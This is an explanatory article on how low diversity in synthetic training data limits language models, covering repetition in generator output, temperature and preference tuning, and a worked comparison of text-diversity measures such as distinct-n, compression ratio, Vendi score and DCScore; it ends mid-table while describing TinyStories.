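# How low diversity in synthetic training data limits language models, and how diversity is measured

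## What synthetic training data is, and why generators repeat themselves

Synthetic data is training text written by a language model rather than a person. The model that writes the text is the generator, and the model that learns from it is the student model. Developers use synthetic data because they can choose its subject, difficulty and format, and can have as much of it as they will pay for. Its best-known weakness is that a generator given the same request thousands of times tends to return the same few subjects, names and phrases. The student model then has only those to learn from.

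The generator receives a prompt, an instruction such as "Write a short story that a small child would understand," and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Both steps repeat until the text ends. This random drawing, called sampling, is the only source of variety as long as the prompt stays the same.

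Developers can also change the prompt from one text to the next. A seed is material added to the prompt to steer a single generation, such as a topic, some keywords, a persona, an example problem or a web page. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) used random words as seeds. One prompt required the verb "decorate", the noun "thunder" and the adjective "ancient", and the generator returned a story about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings down the roof.

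Developers use synthetic text mainly in two stages of training, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token of general text. Eldan and Li trained small models from scratch on only generated stories. Supervised fine-tuning comes later and uses far fewer examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired response. *BARE* (2025), a paper on generating such examples, uses 1,000 of them as an entire fine-tuning set. Most chat models, including most of those used as generators, then go through preference tuning, which raises the probability of responses that human raters or a scoring model prefer.

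### Four kinds of diversity, and coverage

"Diversity" can mean several things, and a dataset can have one kind without the others. Topical diversity is variety in subject matter. Stylistic diversity is variety in manner and format, such as dialogues, textbook pages and forum posts. Lexical diversity is variety in words and phrases, and syntactic diversity is variety in sentence structure. A thousand encyclopedia entries on different subjects, all opening with "X is a", have high topical diversity but low stylistic and syntactic diversity. One fairy tale retold as a ballad, a police report and a set of letters has high stylistic and syntactic diversity but covers only one topic.

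Coverage is the share of the topics, styles or problem types of interest that a dataset contains. Measuring it requires a reference list of what the dataset should contain, so it differs from checking for repetition. A thousand texts about tomatoes could avoid repeating a single phrase and still cover almost nothing of gardening. Strings of random words also hardly repeat, and they cover nothing. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) formalize this distinction in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. They call coverage "recall", the proportion of the reference distribution that the generated samples reach, and note that measures without a reference can give random-looking text a high score.

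### The same prompt, many times

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) measured how much generators repeat themselves. They sent each of four current models five near-identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times per request. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%.

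Evidence from poetry suggests that models can produce a wider range of stories than they usually do, but give the rarer ones very little probability. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found the word "light" in more than 40% of every model's poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, compared with about 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. Yet even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words.

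A made-up case shows what this does to coverage. Suppose 1,000 topics are of interest, and a generator puts half its probability on 10 of them and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 990. Each favored topic then has probability p = 0.05 per text, and each of the others about 0.0005. The chance that a topic is still missing after N texts is (1−p)^N, so the expected number of distinct topics is the sum of 1−(1−p)^N over all topics. With N = 1,000:

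- The 10 favored topics are practically certain to appear.
- Each of the other 990 appears with probability 0.397, which adds about 393.

The dataset covers about 403 topics. If the developer instead uses each topic once as a seed, 1,000 texts cover all 1,000 topics, assuming the generator stays on the topic it receives.

Concentration accounts for only part of that gap. A perfectly even generator, with probability 0.001 on every topic, would still reach only about 632 topics in 1,000 draws, fewer than seeding does, because random drawing repeats some topics and misses others. Generating more text nearly closes the gap in coverage, since the concentrated generator reaches about 994 topics in 10,000 draws. But each favored topic then has around 500 texts and each of the others about five, whereas seeding would give every topic ten.

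Whether a model really puts half its probability on ten topics, as in the example, depends on the prompt. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that when six models were asked for words unrelated to one another, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average. That is less concentrated than the example, but the task explicitly asks for variety. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) had a model complete a sentence about a vibrant North American city 1,000 times. Toronto, Vancouver and New York made up half the answers, and the full set was as varied as a list of about 13 equally common cities.

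### Why raising the temperature helps little

The obvious remedy is to flatten the probabilities. Temperature is the setting that does this. If the generator gives token x the probability q(x), then at temperature t the program draws from

q_t(x) = q(x)^(1/t) / Σ_y q(y)^(1/t).

A temperature of t = 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lowering t below 1 makes the likely tokens even more likely, and as t approaches 0 the program always picks the most likely one. Raising t above 1 shifts probability toward the unlikely tokens. For example, at t = 2, three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 change to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

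Temperature acts on tokens rather than on topics. If it acted on topics directly, the generator in the example would reach about 605 topics in 1,000 draws at t = 2, instead of 403. But at most points in a text nearly all tokens are wrong, and a higher temperature makes them more likely. At a position where 20 tokens make sense and share 99% of the probability, while 50,000 senseless ones share the last 1% evenly, the senseless tokens' share rises to about 7% at t = 1.2 and about 83% at t = 2. Real tails are less even, so these figures overstate how fast text degrades as temperature rises, but the share of senseless tokens does grow. Verine and colleagues estimated that less than 0.1% of the vocabulary carries 90% of the next-token probability in answers to programming problems, and about 4% does in stories.

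Their experimental results match the arithmetic. In code and story writing, a higher temperature raised coverage little or not at all before coverage fell. Coverage first rose clearly only in a toy task, generating multiplications of two-digit numbers, where it later dropped to zero. Wu and Farnia found that one model needed a temperature of about 1.9 for its short continuations to match the variety of its training text. At that setting, 7% of the output fell outside the range of the real continuations.

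Eldan and Li report that their generated stories were very repetitive even at high temperature, so they added random words to their prompts. *BARE* found that changing the generator's temperature between 0.5 and 1.0 could improve a student model's accuracy after fine-tuning, but the gains were generally smaller than those from changing the generation method.

A language model often gives similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but the effect is smaller than a widely cited result suggests. That result comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question from each of 25 models at temperature 1.0. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to a question was above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. At temperature 2.0, with a filter that removes improbable tokens,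 61% of pairs were still above 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that answers to unrelated questions are too low a baseline, because two answers to the same question resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs also score above 0.8, and the original pairs do so two to three times as often.

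Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, while many other images, such as pickpockets and glaciers, appeared less often. Changing the prompt reliably raised the measured variety. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in a mix of languages at temperature 1.0 produced about as much variety as English at temperature 2.0. These results illustrate the basic case for seeds, which move the generator to a different distribution for each text, so that each text can still come from the likely, well-formed part of its distribution.

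### What preference tuning changes

Preference tuning is usually blamed for the concentration, and there is evidence to support this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning then reduced it. But preference tuning can't be the only cause, because Wu and Farnia found that pretrained models already produced less varied text than they were trained on. Variety was 8% to 12% lower with plain sampling, and more than 30% lower when the program always chose the most likely token.

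Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, examined which kind of variety decreases. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks and drew 32 programs per task from Llama models at different stages of training. Each task described an input format but left open what the program should compute. They counted a program as valid if it ran without error on every test input, and two programs as having the same content if they gave identical outputs on all those inputs, even if their code looked different. For stories, they used 100 writing prompts and had a language model judge quality and similarity.

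The table compares models after supervised fine-tuning with related models after preference tuning. Each number is an effect size (Cohen's d), the difference between the group averages in units of standard deviation. A positive value means the measured quantity is higher after preference tuning, and 0.8 counts as large.

| | All programs | Valid programs only | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
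| Validity or quality | +0.97 | – | +2.36 |
| Content variety, counting quality | +0.77 | −1.31 | +1.54 |
| Model-scored variety, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −1.39 | −2.39 |
| Syntactic variety | −1.30 | −0.32 (not significant) | – |
| Lexical variety | −0.83 | −0.05 (not significant) | +1.48 |

The claim that preference tuning narrows form more than content comes from the first column. After tuning, the code looked more alike, but the number of distinct working programs per 32 attempts rose because far more of the attempts worked. Among the working programs alone, content became more repetitive while form hardly changed. In stories, word choice became more varied, but the ideas, leaving quality aside, grew more alike. In one 8-billion-parameter model family, average story quality rose from 59 to 91 out of 100, raw variety fell from 60 to 25, and the measure that combines them barely changed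 (20 to 19).

"Form more than content" is true of unfiltered code but shouldn't be generalized beyond it. Someone building a dataset usually discards failed outputs and fills a fixed quota with the rest, so the middle column is the relevant one for code. A preference-tuned generator gives more distinct usable programs per prompt, but a larger share of the programs kept are duplicates.

### Two ways narrow data could hurt a student

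The simpler concern is that synthetic data may leave out some topics entirely. In the worked example, the unseeded dataset has nothing on 597 of the 1,000 topics, so a student model pretrained only on that dataset gets no training text about them. The loss may be slight in fine-tuning, because pretraining has already covered most subjects and the student only needs to learn how to respond.

The other worry is that some patterns are so frequent in the data that the student learns them as rules. Training rewards whatever predicts the next token, so if every quarrel in a dataset ends with an apology, the student lowers its error by predicting the apology with near-certainty. The training objective doesn't distinguish a habit of the generator from a fact about language or the world. Topic seeds don't solve this problem, because texts on a thousand topics can all have the same five-paragraph structure.

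Hamilton and Mimno's attempt to trace the lighthouse stories complicates the second account. In the public training data of the OLMo 3 model family, only 3.8% of the stories used after pretraining contained any of the eleven words. "Elias" occurred about 53 times per million words in those stories, compared with 2,428 in the stories the four models generated. A pattern can therefore dominate a model's output even if it appears in a small share of the training data. The share of stories containing any of the eleven words was higher in the preference-tuning and reinforcement-learning data (8.0% and 10.9%) than in the supervised fine-tuning data (3.0%), which suggests that the training method amplifies some patterns far beyond their frequency. These results don't show whether ordinary pretraining on synthetic text has a similar effect.

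Both explanations are hypotheses, with different predictions. If missing content harms the student model, adding topics should help even when every text keeps the same style, and the model's errors should cluster on the omitted topics. If overlearned patterns cause the harm, varying the style should help even when the topics stay the same, and the model should make errors on familiar subjects when the wording is unfamiliar. Either test is easily confounded, because a change that adds variety often also changes the quality, difficulty or amount of the text.

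## How text diversity is measured

To find out whether missing topics or overlearned patterns hurt a student model, researchers have to measure the two separately, and no single score does that. The standard measures count repeated phrases, compare texts in pairs, look for recurring sentence structures or group texts by meaning. Four short sentences are enough to show how much the results can differ:

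- The cat sat on the mat.
- The dog sat on the mat.
- A kitten rested upon some carpet.
- Bond prices fell again last March.

The cat and dog sentences share most of their words. The kitten sentence means nearly the same as the cat sentence but shares no words with it. All three animal sentences have the same grammatical structure, while the bond sentence differs from them in wording, structure and topic. The calculations below ignore capitals and full stops.

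### Repeated words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The oldest of the common measures, distinct-n, is the share of n-grams in the dataset that are different from one another:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams).

The example has 24 words, 18 of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.75. Within sentences, 17 of the 20 two-word runs are different, as are 14 of the 16 three-word runs and 11 of the 12 four-word runs. N-gram diversity is the sum of these four ratios, here 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.875 + 0.917 = 3.39 out of a possible 4. The kitten sentence raises the score exactly as much as the bond sentence does, because a paraphrase in new words counts as new. The score also falls as a dataset grows, because writers keep reusing common words, so one chapter will usually score higher than the whole book.

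Self-repetition counts only phrases of four words that recur in other texts. For a text d with k four-word runs, the score is

SRS(d) = log(N_1 + N_2 + … + N_k + 1),

where N_i is the number of other texts that contain the i-th run. The dataset's score is the average over its texts. In the example only "sat on the mat" recurs, so the cat and dog sentences score log 2 = 0.69, the other two score 0, and the average is 0.35. This measure is good at finding stock phrases, but a generator that changes one word in every four escapes it entirely.

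The compression ratio is the original size of the dataset divided by its compressed size, and a higher ratio means more repetitive text. The usual program is gzip, which replaces repeated runs of characters with pointers to earlier occurrences and gives common characters shorter codes. The ratio can be roughly calculated by hand by counting each word or pointer as one unit and letting no pointer cross the end of a sentence. The dog sentence becomes three units, a pointer to "the", the word "dog" and a pointer to "sat on the mat". This reduces the 24 words to 21 units, a ratio of 1.14.

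Real ratios are higher because of the shorter codes. *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data* (Chaudhary, 2025) gives the example of "Call an Uber" followed by 100 copies of "Play the music", which compresses by a factor of 16.3. Human-written news summaries compress by a factor of about 2.3 even when they share almost no phrases, so the guide's ratio of 1 for entirely unique texts is too low for ordinary English. Gzip's pointers also reach back at most 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words, so it can't find a story that recurs every 10,000 words, and reordering the texts can change the score. The section on K2-Horizon discusses a different compressor, WZIP.

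### Comparing texts in pairs

Homogenization scores are averages of the similarity between two texts, taken over all pairs in a dataset D:

hom(D) = 1 / (|D|(|D|−1)) × Σ sim(d, d′), summed over all d ≠ d′.

They differ only in the similarity function. Self-BLEU uses BLEU, which translation researchers developed to compare a machine's output with a human reference. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other, then takes the fourth root of the product of the four shares. It also penalizes texts shorter than the reference. For the cat and dog sentences, the shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. Their product is 1/12, and its fourth root is 0.54. The other five pairs have no words in common and score 0, so Self-BLEU for the corpus is 0.54/6 = 0.09.

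ROUGE-L instead uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The cat and dog sentences share five of their six words in order, which gives a score of 0.83 for the pair and 0.14 for the corpus. Neither measure reflects that the cat and kitten sentences mean the same thing.

Embeddings are meant to fix this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts placed close together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If the three pairs of animal sentences each have a similarity of 0.8 and the three pairs that include the bond sentence each have a similarity of 0, the average over all six pairs is 0.4. BERTScore, also commonly used, compares embeddings of individual tokens rather than of whole texts. Tevet and Berant (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating the Evaluation of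 Diversity in Natural Language Generation* that any such similarity function can be turned into a diversity measure by averaging it over all pairs and reversing the sign.

Average pairwise similarity becomes insensitive to further increases in diversity once a dataset is fairly varied, whichever similarity function is used. If a dataset consists of m equally large groups of identical texts, with nothing in common between groups, the average similarity is about 1/m. Going from 2 groups to 4 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25, but going from 100 to 200 lowers it only from 0.01 to 0.005.

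The average over pairs also hides duplicates. If every text in a corpus of a million has one exact copy in the corpus, only about one pair in a million is a duplicate pair, so the average hardly changes. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would have about a 1% chance of containing even one duplicate pair.

### Recurring sentence structures

For sentence structure, researchers replace each word with its part of speech and look for repetition in the resulting tags. The three animal sentences all become determiner, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, determiner, noun. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, call a sequence of tags a template if it recurs at least a chosen number of times. They proposed three scores:

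- The template rate is the share of texts with at least one template. With templates six tags long and a threshold of two occurrences, it is 3/4 in the example.
- Templates per token is the average number of templates per text divided by the average number of words, here 0.75/6 = 0.125.
- The part-of-speech compression ratio applies gzip to the tags instead of the words. The hand method reduces the 24 tags to 13 units, a ratio of 1.85, compared with 1.14 for the words.

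In one experiment, nine models summarized film reviews, medical studies and news articles, with 500 inputs of each kind. The 100 most frequent sequences of part-of-speech tags in a collection counted as its templates. For film reviews, an average of 95% of the models' summaries contained a template six tags long, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. Changing the sampling temperature made almost no difference for one model, whose rate stayed between about 96% and 98% at every setting.

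A longer text has more chances to contain a template, so the comparison looks quite different per token. In the film summaries, OLMo-7B and GPT-4o both had 0.041 templates per token, Llama-3-70B had 0.151, and the human-written reference summaries had 0.040. In the medical summaries, seven of the nine models had fewer templates per token than the human writers, who also follow a formula in such reviews. So the 95% figure partly reflects text length and partly a real difference, which is large for some models.

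Shaib, Elazar and colleagues also investigated where the templates come from. About 75% of OLMo-7B's templates were among the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with 34% of other sequences. The model already predicted the templates better than other text at the first checkpoint tested, after 4 billion tokens. Most of these patterns therefore come from pretraining, but that doesn't explain why some models use them so much more often than people do.

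Using the top 100 sequences works poorly on large datasets. In a corpus of several million long documents, almost every document would contain at least one of the 100 most common sequences, so the template rate would be close to 100% regardless of who wrote the documents.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is sometimes listed with the diversity measures, but it measures something else. It is a language model's average uncertainty about a text of N tokens:

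PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)).

Perplexity measures how poorly a fixed model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A generated dataset with high perplexity may seem varied, but perplexity is calculated for each text separately, so a million copies of one odd sentence have the same perplexity as a single copy. Random words also have very high perplexity.

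The other way to use perplexity is to test the generator on text written by people. Tevet and Berant note that a chatbot that gives all its probability to "I don't know" would have infinite perplexity on any other reply. But a model that gives every word in the vocabulary equal probability also has very high perplexity, even though its output is as varied as possible. A high value can therefore mean either too little variety or too much. Perplexity computed from the generator's raw probabilities also leaves out the effect of sampling settings such as temperature, which change what it writes.

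### Clusters and effective numbers

K-means is an algorithm that divides embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, each with a center. The associated diversity score, inertia, is the sum of squared distances from each text's embedding h_j to the center c(j) of its cluster:

inertia = Σ_j ‖h_j − c(j)‖².

With two clusters and the similarities assumed above, the animal sentences form one cluster and the bond sentence forms the other, giving an inertia of 0.4. The inertia would be 1.8 with one cluster and 0 with four, so scores can be compared only when the number of clusters is the same. Because inertia is a sum, duplicating the whole dataset also doubles the inertia, which makes the dataset look more varied.

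Ecologists use a better-behaved measure of diversity, the effective number of species. This is the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the actual mix. It equals the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i is the share of species i. Applied to the words of the example, the formula gives 16.0 effective words, slightly fewer than the 18 different words because "the" occurs four times.

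That formula treats any two species as completely different. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended it to items that are partly similar. The Vendi score takes a table K of the similarities between all n texts, with 1 for the similarity of each text to itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ_i of the resulting table add up to 1, so they can take the place of the species' shares:

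Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i).

For two texts with similarity s, the table K/2 has 1/2 on the diagonal and s/2 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are (1+s)/2 and (1−s)/2.

| Similarity s | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Two unrelated texts count as two, two identical texts count as one, and two half-similar texts count as 1.75.

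The score for the four example sentences depends on the similarity function. With ROUGE-L, the eigenvalues are 0.458, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.042, and the score is 3.26, which means the corpus is as diverse as about three and a quarter completely different sentences. With the assumed embedding similarities, the eigenvalues are 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score is 2.52. If similarity is 1 for identical grammar and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.75. All three scores are correct because each measures a different kind of diversity.

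Friedman and Dieng applied the Vendi score to image captions, using n-gram overlap as the similarity. Five captions by different people scored 4.88, while five from a model that searched for the most probable captions scored about 3. In a test on computer-generated molecules, average pairwise similarity ranked one generator among the most diverse, but the Vendi score ranked it last because its output contained groups of identical or nearly identical molecules.

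*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, the order q, that determines how much rare items count. The ordinary score has q = 1. With embedding similarities, the example sentences score 3.8 at q = 0.1 and 1.5 at infinite order, where only the largest eigenvalue matters. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

Faults in the embeddings still distort the Vendi score. Many embedding models assign some similarity even to unrelated texts. If that similarity is 0.2 for every pair, a thousand unrelated texts score 412 instead of 1,000. The size of the embeddings also limits the score. When similarity is the inner product of embeddings with d numbers each, at most d eigenvalues are above zero, so the score can't exceed d. With embeddings of 768 numbers, a corpus of a billion documents can score no more than 768,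 however many topics it covers.

### DCScore: diversity as a classification task

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, start from the idea that texts are diverse if one can easily tell them apart. Their DCScore treats every text as a category of its own and computes the probability of assigning each text to its own category instead of to another text's. It begins with the same table of similarities K as the Vendi score. A softmax, the function that turns a row of numbers into probabilities adding up to 1, then gives

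P[i,j] = exp(K[i,j]/τ) / Σ_m exp(K[i,m]/τ).

The score is the sum of the diagonal entries P[i,i]. The parameter τ controls how sharply the softmax separates similar texts. It is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the generator's temperature.

With τ = 0.1 and the embedding similarities assumed above, each animal sentence has a 0.79 probability of being assigned to its own category, and the bond sentence has a probability of almost 1, for a total of 3.36 across all the sentences. With τ = 1, the probabilities fall to 0.33 and 0.48, and the total falls to 1.47.

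Zhu and colleagues show that DCScore satisfies four axioms, which they take from work on measuring biodiversity:

- **Effective number:** The score runs from 1, when all texts are identical, to n, when all are distinct.
- **Identical samples:** Merging a dataset with an exact copy of itself leaves the score unchanged. The copies halve each text's probability of landing in its own category, but there are twice as many texts.
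- **Symmetry:** The order of the texts doesn't matter.
- **Monotonicity:** Adding a text raises the score less if it resembles the texts already there.

DCScore meets the upper limit in the effective-number axiom only approximately. Four sentences with zero similarity to one another should score 4, but they score 4.00 at τ = 0.1 and 1.90 at τ = 1. Zhu and colleagues state that they used cosine similarity and τ = 1. Ten unrelated texts would then score about 2.3, yet their plots show scores near 10 for ten texts. They probably used inner products of embeddings that they hadn't scaled to length 1, which would make the similarities much larger. Anyone comparing DCScores from two projects needs to know both τ and the scale of the similarities. Chaudhary's version of the score also differs because it takes the mean of the diagonal instead of the sum.

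Copying every sentence of the example once shows which measures satisfy the axiom on identical samples:

| Measure | Four sentences | Each sentence copied once | More varied if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-gram diversity | 3.39 | 1.70 | higher |
| Self-repetition | 0.35 | 1.59 | lower |
| Compression ratio (by hand) | 1.14 | 1.92 | lower |
| Part-of-speech compression ratio (by hand) | 1.85 | 2.82 | lower |
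| Self-BLEU | 0.09 | 0.22 | lower |
| Template rate | 0.75 | 1.00 | lower |
| K-means inertia, two clusters | 0.40 | 0.80 | higher |
| Vendi score, embeddings | 2.52 | 2.52 | higher |
| DCScore, τ = 0.1 | 3.36 | 3.36 | higher |

Whether a diversity score should change when text in a corpus is duplicated depends on the score's purpose. A score used to find wasted tokens should change, but one used to measure the range of subjects should stay the same, because the copied corpus covers the same subjects as the original.

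### Length, sample size and cost

Differences in text length are the most common reason for misleading comparisons. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) computed nine scores for human-written news texts and for summaries by six models, using 500 articles from each of two news collections. The table gives some of their compression ratios for one collection, before and after they cut all texts about the same article to the length of the shortest.

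| Text | Average words | Ratio, full text | Ratio, cut to equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| First three sentences of the article | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Human-written summary | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 summary | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Llama-2 summary | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| StableLM summary | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

At full length, the articles look more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries of them. When the texts are cut to equal length, the articles are slightly less repetitive than the summaries and no longer differ in repetitiveness from their own openings. The most repetitive model also changes, from StableLM to Llama-2. But cutting introduces its own bias, because it keeps only the beginnings of texts, where stock openings are most likely, and discards any repetition near the end.

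Text length affects self-repetition scores even more. For most of the texts, the published score is close to the logarithm of the number of four-word runs in a text of average length. Human summaries have about 49 such runs, and log 49 is 3.9, compared with a published score of 3.8. Full articles have about 449, and log 449 is 6.1, compared with 6.2. The scores would follow this pattern if the software included each text when counting the texts that contain its phrases, which the formula does not do. Differences between published self-repetition scores may therefore reflect length more than repetition.

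The Vendi score also depends on the number of texts. A sample of 100 texts can't score above 100, even if it comes from a corpus with a thousand topics. A fair comparison of two datasets requires samples of the same size, and preferably several random samples from each, because one sample may be more varied than another by chance.

Computing time limits which measures are practical. Comparing all pairs among 50,000 texts takes 1.25 billion comparisons, and a million texts take 500 billion. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues estimated that Self-BLEU and the other homogenization scores would take 48 to 800 hours for a dataset of about 50,000 instructions, and they left these scores out for the instruction datasets they studied. The compression ratio needs only one pass through the text.

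Whether DCScore or the Vendi score is faster to compute depends on the similarity function, although Zhu and colleagues present DCScore as the faster one. In general, both scores require all n² similarities between n texts. The Vendi score then requires eigenvalues, which take on the order of n³ steps, while DCScore's softmax takes n². On 64,000 short film-review texts, with a similarity function that isn't a plain inner product, DCScore took 117 seconds and the Vendi score took 449. With plain inner products, the Vendi score can be computed by a shortcut whose running time grows only in proportion to n, and it took 76 seconds, compared with 112 for DCScore. Cosine similarity is a plain inner product once the embeddings have length 1, so the Vendi score is usually faster for very large datasets.

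### Which measures to report

Many of the scores duplicate one another. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues found that the compression ratio correlates strongly with measures that count different words and n-grams, so reporting those as well adds little. It correlates only moderately with self-repetition and weakly with Self-BLEU. They recommend reporting the compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU, together with the part-of-speech compression ratio, which most often separated human-written from model-written summaries. They also recommend always giving the average text length.

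Low correlation with other scores doesn't make a score worth reporting, since random numbers would also correlate weakly. The homogenization score based on BERTScore correlated weakly with the compression ratio, but it ranged only from 0.667 to 0.702 across the six models, with human summaries in the middle at 0.683. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues advise against relying on it. Self-BLEU also varied little for most sources in their data, which scored between 0 and 0.003. Only two models scored higher, at 0.036 and 0.047.

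The recommended measures tend to agree when texts are similar in length. In a set of essays averaging 370 to 375 words, those by people writing alone were the most varied on every score, followed by those written with help from GPT-3 and then from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. Their compression ratios were 2.90, 2.94 and 3.06, respectively.

Compression ratios also separated synthetic from human-written training data in a comparison of five fine-tuning datasets. Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca, both largely written by language models, had ratios of 4.19 and 3.12, while three datasets written by people had ratios of 2.58 to 2.89. The gap remained after the researchers reduced all five to the same number of instructions and cut the instructions to the same length, with ratios of 6.04 and 3.30 for the synthetic datasets and 2.37 to 2.83 for the others.

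None of the recommended scores measures topical diversity. A developer still needs embeddings or a reference list to measure it, and needs to check the text's quality, because random words also score as varied.

### Checking the measures against people

A diversity measure should agree with an independent standard. Tevet and Berant used two. In the first, a model wrote sets of ten responses at different temperatures, and a good measure should rise with the temperature. In the second, each human worker wrote five replies with different content, then chose one and rephrased it five times. Both sets of replies vary in wording, but only the first set varies in content. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the temperature and with the content condition, where 1 is perfect agreement.

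| | Temperature: story endings | Temperature: replies | Temperature: sentence completions | Content: story endings | Content: replies | Content: sentence completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Tevet and Berant found that counting n-grams detected changes in temperature better than embeddings or human raters did, but was the worst of the three at detecting differences in content. They concluded that temperature mostly changes form rather than meaning, which fits the previous section's finding that temperature does little for coverage. The embeddings they tested date from 2019, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap with human raters.

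This result weakens the evidence for DCScore. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-2 models write film reviews and story endings at 21 temperatures, and DCScore's rank correlation with temperature was between 0.978 and 0.997. But distinct-n reached 0.970 to 0.994 on the same data, so the test barely distinguishes a good measure of content from a count of phrases. K-means inertia had a correlation of only −0.11 in one of the eight settings, possibly because the number of clusters was fixed.

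They also asked three people to compare sets of five texts. DCScore's correlation was between 0.79 and 0.90 with the human rankings, and between 0.61 and 0.91 with GPT-4's. These sets again differed only in temperature, so they don't test content separately either. A content test like Tevet and Berant's would be more informative.

Human ratings are a limited standard for testing diversity metrics. Tevet and Berant found that people struggle to judge sets of more than ten responses, and that they rate a varied set as less diverse if its quality is low. No one can read a corpus of billions of words and say how diverse it is, so metrics can only be checked against human ratings of small sets. A metric that agrees with people on ten responses may not measure the diversity of a whole corpus accurately.

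The last way to test a diversity measure is to compare its scores with the performance of student models, which are trained on the generated data. Zhu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training film-review classifiers on data generated at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. Without examples in the generator's prompt, accuracy rose with DCScore, from 89.1% to 89.7% to 90.4%. With examples, the classifier trained on the most varied dataset was at first worse than the one trained on the middle dataset, and overtook it only after longer training. The test reviews came from the same generated datasets, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety helps on reviews written by people. Researchers have since compared newer measures with student performance. These include the LLM cluster score, for which a language model sorts small random samples into groups, and, for math problems, G-Vendi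 and optimal-transport measures.

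## Stories generated from random words: TinyStories and SimpleStories

Eldan and Li suspected that small language models write incoherent English because ordinary training text covers too many facts and subjects for models of that size. They therefore limited their TinyStories dataset to short stories, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that a three- or four-year-old could understand. The stories still had to vary, or models trained on them would learn only a handful of plots.

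### Three random words per story

Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story, a program picked one word of each kind at random, and the prompt required the generator to use all three. The prompt also listed randomly chosen story features, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. Eldan and Li adopted this method because stories generated without random words were repetitive, but they published no measurements of that repetition.

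If the list held 500 words of each kind, there would be 125 million combinations, and each word would seed one story in 500. The method thus guarantees that the stories cover the vocabulary, including words the generator would rarely produce unprompted, but not that they cover a range of plots, because many different words fit into the same plot.

Random words shift a generator's output even when they are unrelated to the request. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) added a random word or sentence to the start of each prompt and collected 100 responses to each. Common answers became less frequent and rare ones more frequent.

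### What the small models learned

Using only these stories, Eldan and Li trained models with roughly 1 million to 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then wrote about 50 story beginnings by hand and had each model complete every beginning ten times. GPT-4 graded the completions out of 10.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
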